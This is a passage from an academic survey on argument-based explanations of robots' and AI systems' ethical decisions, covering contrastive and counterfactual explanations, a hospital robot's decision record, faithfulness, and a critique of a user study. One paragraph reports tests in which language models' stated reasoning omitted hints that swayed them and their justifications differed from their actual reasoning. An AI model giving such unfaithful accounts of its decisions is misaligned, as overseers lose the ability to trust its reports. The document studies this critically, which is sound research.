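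A minimal justification can also be too short to be useful. When the patient has refused her medication, nothing attacks the eldercare robot's argument for warning her, so that argument is a sufficient justification on its own. But it does not explain why the robot did not go to its charger, which a nurse might want to know.

### Why this and not that

To answer the nurse, Liao and colleagues look for an accepted argument that attacks the argument for charging, and find the one based on clause 7 of the learned principle. Under that clause, preventing some harm to the patient matters more here than being ready for work, even at some cost to her autonomy. Only the differences between the two actions matter, so the explanation can be shortened by leaving out the duty to do good to the patient, on which warning and charging do equally badly.

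The relevant reasons depend on the alternative the person has in mind. If the parents ask why the home called the police instead of telling only them, the answer is the ranking of values. If they ask why the home acted instead of doing nothing, the answer is that they had asked it to tell them about bad behaviour, and no party objected.

For many questions, the system first has to work out what the alternative would have been. Krarup and colleagues do this for whole plans:

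1. The user asks why the plan includes one action rather than another, and chooses a moral principle.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include pulling the lever".
3. A planner looks for a plan that satisfies both the constraint and the principle. If there is none, it drops the principle and tries again.
4. The system works out why each of the two plans is permissible or impermissible.
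5. It presents the difference, and the user can ask another question.

In one example, a railway conductor uses a planning system that must do no harm. A train is about to kill five people, and the system recommends not diverting it towards one person. The conductor asks why the system does not recommend pulling the lever. The explanation is that refraining is permissible because the five deaths are not an effect of the conductor's action, while pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes one death.

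The conductor then asks again and chooses utilitarianism. Now the answer is that refraining is permissible under the do-no-harm principle and that pulling the lever is permissible under utilitarianism, since saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor pulls the lever. This answer is misleading because it judges each option by a different principle. Under either principle alone, one of the options is impermissible. The system should at least apply the same principle to both options. Otherwise, users can keep switching principles until they find a justification for what they already wanted to do.

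People may also ask what would have changed the decision. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) recommends counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the weights of arguments, or of the links between them, that would give an option a desired strength. These explanations help a person challenge a decision, but they could also help a party manipulate the next one by showing which weight to exaggerate.

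A counterfactual about weights or scores is often less useful than one about facts. The eldercare robot would have put charging before warning if charging had prevented as much harm as the warning did. This is correct, but neither the patient nor the nurse can do anything with it. They would rather hear which fact would have made a difference, such as the patient taking her tablet. The robot could find out by changing each of its ten yes-or-no facts in turn and rerunning the decision, which takes only ten runs. (It would miss cases in which two facts have to change together.)

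### A record of the hospital robot's decision

Take the decision in which the hospital robot recharged although there was a 0.1 probability that a life was at risk. The stored graph of Baum and colleagues contains most of what traceability requires, but designers also have to record where the probabilities came from and who wrote each principle. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee wrote the rescue principle and the manufacturer wrote the battery principle. The record could then look like this:

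| Entry | Answer the request | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Possible case | a life is at risk | the request is minor and the battery cannot cover it |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Source of the probability | the ward's log of past requests | the ward's log of past requests |
| Principle that applies | only answering is permissible | only charging is permissible |
| Author of the principle | ethics committee | manufacturer |
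| Rank of the principle | higher class | lower class |
| Relevance | 20 | 2 |
| Moral force | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected utility | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.8 |

In the record, the moral reasons alone favoured answering the request, by 2.0 to 1.8, but expected utility favoured charging by 1.0. This outweighed the moral difference of 0.2, so the robot went to recharge. The obvious explanation, that it did so because the request was probably minor, is therefore wrong, or at least badly incomplete. An accurate short explanation would be that the principles slightly favoured going to the patient, but the robot's other aims favoured charging by more. A nurse might well reply that those aims should not have counted.

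The methods that work for the smart home fail on this graph. No argument attacks another, so there is no chain of defence to extract. The smallest set of arguments that leads to the same decision excludes the rescue argument, because the robot would have charged without it. An explanation based on that set would omit the possible emergency, which is what the nurse most needs to know about. For a weighted graph, it seems better to give the strongest reason on each side and the margin between the totals.

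The record gives no reason for the numbers 20, 3 and 4. The committee's ranking requires only that the rescue principle have a relevance above 2. The robot charges if that relevance is 15 and answers if it is 30, because the decision changes at 28. Both values satisfy the ranking, so the ranking does not explain the decision. The decision depends on the exact value, which an engineer may have picked without asking the committee.

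The utilities have the same problem. An investigator could break the 4 down into the probabilities and utilities of particular outcomes, such as the penalty for a flat battery, if the robot stored them. But the graph would still have no argument about why the penalty was that high. The only remedy is a note from whoever set the number, explaining the reason for it, which the robot cannot generate. For the relevance, the reason could be the lowest probability of an emergency at which the hospital wanted the robot to answer. An engineer could then check whether a relevance of 20 produces that threshold.

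### How ethics and explanation constrain each other

Designers who want people to follow the robot's reasons need a decision rule with certain properties. Yin and colleagues propose that a ranking of options should be monotonic, meaning that more support for an option never lowers its rank. Without this property, the robot might leave a patient because it had found another reason to stay, and an honest explanation of that decision would make no sense to a nurse. They also ask for robustness, so that small changes in the evidence do not cause large or counterintuitive changes in the ranking. According to them, many common methods for computing the strength of arguments are monotonic, but it is unclear whether any are robust in this sense.

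Such restrictions have moral drawbacks. If additional facts can turn a reason for an action into a reason against it, as particularists hold, designers using a monotonic rule must add a separate argument for each such case. This takes more work, but it gives the robot an argument to cite. The drawbacks are more serious when the most accurate rule is too complex for anyone to understand. If a formula with fifty interacting weights missed fewer emergencies than five ranked rules, a hospital would have to decide how many additional missed emergencies to accept in exchange for a robot whose decisions people can understand.

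The robot's moral principles also limit what an explanation may contain, because giving an explanation is itself an action. If a visitor asks why the robot went into R2, a full answer may reveal the patient's diagnosis. The robot could give the visitor a less detailed answer, provided it is not false, and keep the full record for the staff.

An explanation can expose a bad principle. The hospital robot's record, for example, shows that the robot's other aims outweighed a possible emergency. But a fluent justification can also make a bad decision seem more credible. Yin and colleagues cite studies of systems that make a recommendation and then explain it. Users tend either to rely on the recommendation too much or to dismiss it without enough thought.

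Their own medical illustration shows how this could happen. A graph connects symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to treatments. Antivirals and antibiotics both come out with a strength of 0.40, and a bronchodilator gets 0.31. Yin and colleagues then explain the score for antivirals by the high fever, the cough and the positive PCR test. A doctor who saw only this explanation would probably prescribe antivirals, although antibiotics did equally well. (They stress that the example is simplified and has no clinical validation.)

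They therefore favour evaluative AI, in which the system presents several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, and a person decides. This suits a doctor with time to think, but some robots have to act before anybody can read their arguments. Such a robot could still use part of the idea by starting its report with the strongest reason against its decision.

### Arguments that decided and arguments fitted afterwards

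Yin and colleagues call explanations from systems that compute their results with arguments "by definition faithful". This is right in a limited sense, because if the final score depends only on the graph and a known formula, an explanation that correctly describes both also describes how the score was computed. But it doesn't cover how the graph was made. If a language model invented the symptom weights, a faithful account of the arithmetic would not explain why the model produced those weights. A correct description of the graph can also be selective, like the one that mentions only antivirals.

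The eldercare robot is an intermediate case. It chooses by sorting its actions, and Liao and colleagues construct arguments that select the same actions, as long as the preferences do not form a cycle. The arguments are therefore a translation of the decision procedure. They are fairly trustworthy because they use the same scores and clauses as the sorting. A proof that the results match would be much less reassuring if the arguments were built from different information.

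When a shield restricts a learned policy, as in the bridge world, the shield's rules faithfully explain why the agent did not take the forbidden actions, but not why it chose one permitted action over another. If an agent that has to wait in front of the bridge walks west instead of standing still, it does so because of its learned values. An explanation that cited only the duty to wait would be true but would not explain why the agent walked west, which may be what somebody is asking.

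Baum and colleagues also consider a robot whose decisions come from a black box, such as a neural network. Somebody could derive the argument graph afterwards from the robot's behaviour, but the arguments might then be rationalisations in the pejorative sense. They leave this problem to future research and suggest starting by trying to falsify the explanations through predictions.

Suppose a black-box robot has learned to neglect requests from R3, perhaps because the room is far away. The patient there has so far asked only for water, so an analyst can fit the argument "requests of low priority can wait" to every decision in the log. This argument and the true cause would lead to different decisions only when the patient in R3 needs reanimation or a patient in R1 wants water, so an analyst should test those cases in a simulator. Matching the robot's decisions on another thousand ordinary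 requests would provide almost no evidence that the explanation is faithful.

Language models raise the same difficulty because they produce fluent reasons for almost anything. Researchers can test them by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint's influence. In the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, the models' accounts mostly did not. In 2026 tests by Henselmans and colleagues, models often justified a moral verdict with a different type of argument from the one in their reasoning. In those cases, the reasoning and the justification cannot both be complete accounts of how the model decided, although the mismatch does not prove the justification false, since two good arguments can support the same verdict.

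These results count against using a model's stated reasoning as the record of a decision. They do not rule out using a model to supply arguments, as in the claim-checking system of Freedman and colleagues. There, a fixed algorithm computes the answer from the argument graph, so the explanation is faithful from the graph onwards. Why the model gave an objection a strength of 0.6 remains as unclear as why an engineer chose a relevance of 20, although the engineer can be asked.

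### What studies with people have found

Krarup and colleagues tested whether explanations of a robot's moral judgement help people predict its next judgement. They recruited 300 participants online and excluded anyone who took less than three minutes or more than half an hour, which left 245, although the six group sizes they list add up to 242. The mean age was 27.

Each participant read the lever version of the trolley problem, followed by a robot's judgement and its reason. The reason was deontological ("pulling a lever is not inherently bad"), utilitarian or based on doing no harm. Half the groups also read the robot's judgement of the alternative, which made the explanation contrastive. Participants then read about the man on the bridge and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgements. The table compares the ratings with those of participants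 who read the utilitarian explanation.

| Predicted judgement | After the deontological explanation | After the do-no-harm explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man is ethical | less likely | less likely |
| Refraining is ethical | more likely | more likely |
| Neither is ethical | more likely, but significantly so only with the contrastive version | more likely |

The explanations affected the predictions. The best evidence comes from the 41 people who read the non-contrastive deontological explanation and the 39 who read the utilitarian one. Both groups learned that the robot considered pulling the lever permissible, and only the reason differed. The deontological group thought the robot was much less likely to approve of pushing the man, so they must have applied the reason to the new case. The do-no-harm groups provide weaker evidence because their robot had judged pulling the lever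 impermissible, and they could have carried over that verdict without understanding the reason.

It is less clear how much the explanations helped. Every group received a reason, so we don't know how well people would have predicted the robot's judgements from its verdict alone. Krarup and colleagues also compare ratings between groups without reporting how many predictions were right. Some of the differences suggest that participants made mistakes. Refraining is permissible in the bridge case under both the deontological and the do-no-harm principle, so participants in those two groups who understood the robot should have rejected "neither is ethical". But both groups rated this judgement as more likely than the utilitarian group did.

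Contrastive explanations did not have a significantly greater effect than the others. The two largest differences came close to significance (p = 0.07 and p = 0.065). In one, the contrastive do-no-harm explanation made people more confident, correctly, that refraining was permissible, and in the other, the contrastive deontological explanation made them more confident, wrongly, that nothing was permissible. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may draw the contrast for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information.

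The reported statistics also seem to treat each person's four ratings as independent, which they are not, so the p-values may be too small. Participants had to learn only a one-sentence principle from one famous dilemma and apply it to another. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that principles with several rules, such as double effect, or plans with many steps could be harder to understand.

The study does not show whether argument-based explanations are better than other kinds, because the reasons came from logical formulas and participants never saw arguments attack one another. The closest evidence is a 1995 study by Ye and Johnson. According to Liao and colleagues, it found that justifications changed users' attitudes to an expert system more than traces of its steps or descriptions of its strategy did. But users' attitudes can change without their understanding the system better, and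 the change would be harmful if the system's advice was bad. Krarup and colleagues likewise cite a 2019 study of a robot by Edmonds and colleagues, in which the components that best fostered trust were not necessarily those that led to the best performance.

Neither Baum and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report testing their explanations on people. A useful experiment would show nurses the same robot decisions with the verdict alone, with a list of the most important factors, or with a chain of defence. The researchers would then change one fact in each case and ask the nurses what the robot would do. Some decisions should come from a deliberately bad principle, so that the researchers can also measure how often each kind of explanation leads nurses to approve a decision they should reject.
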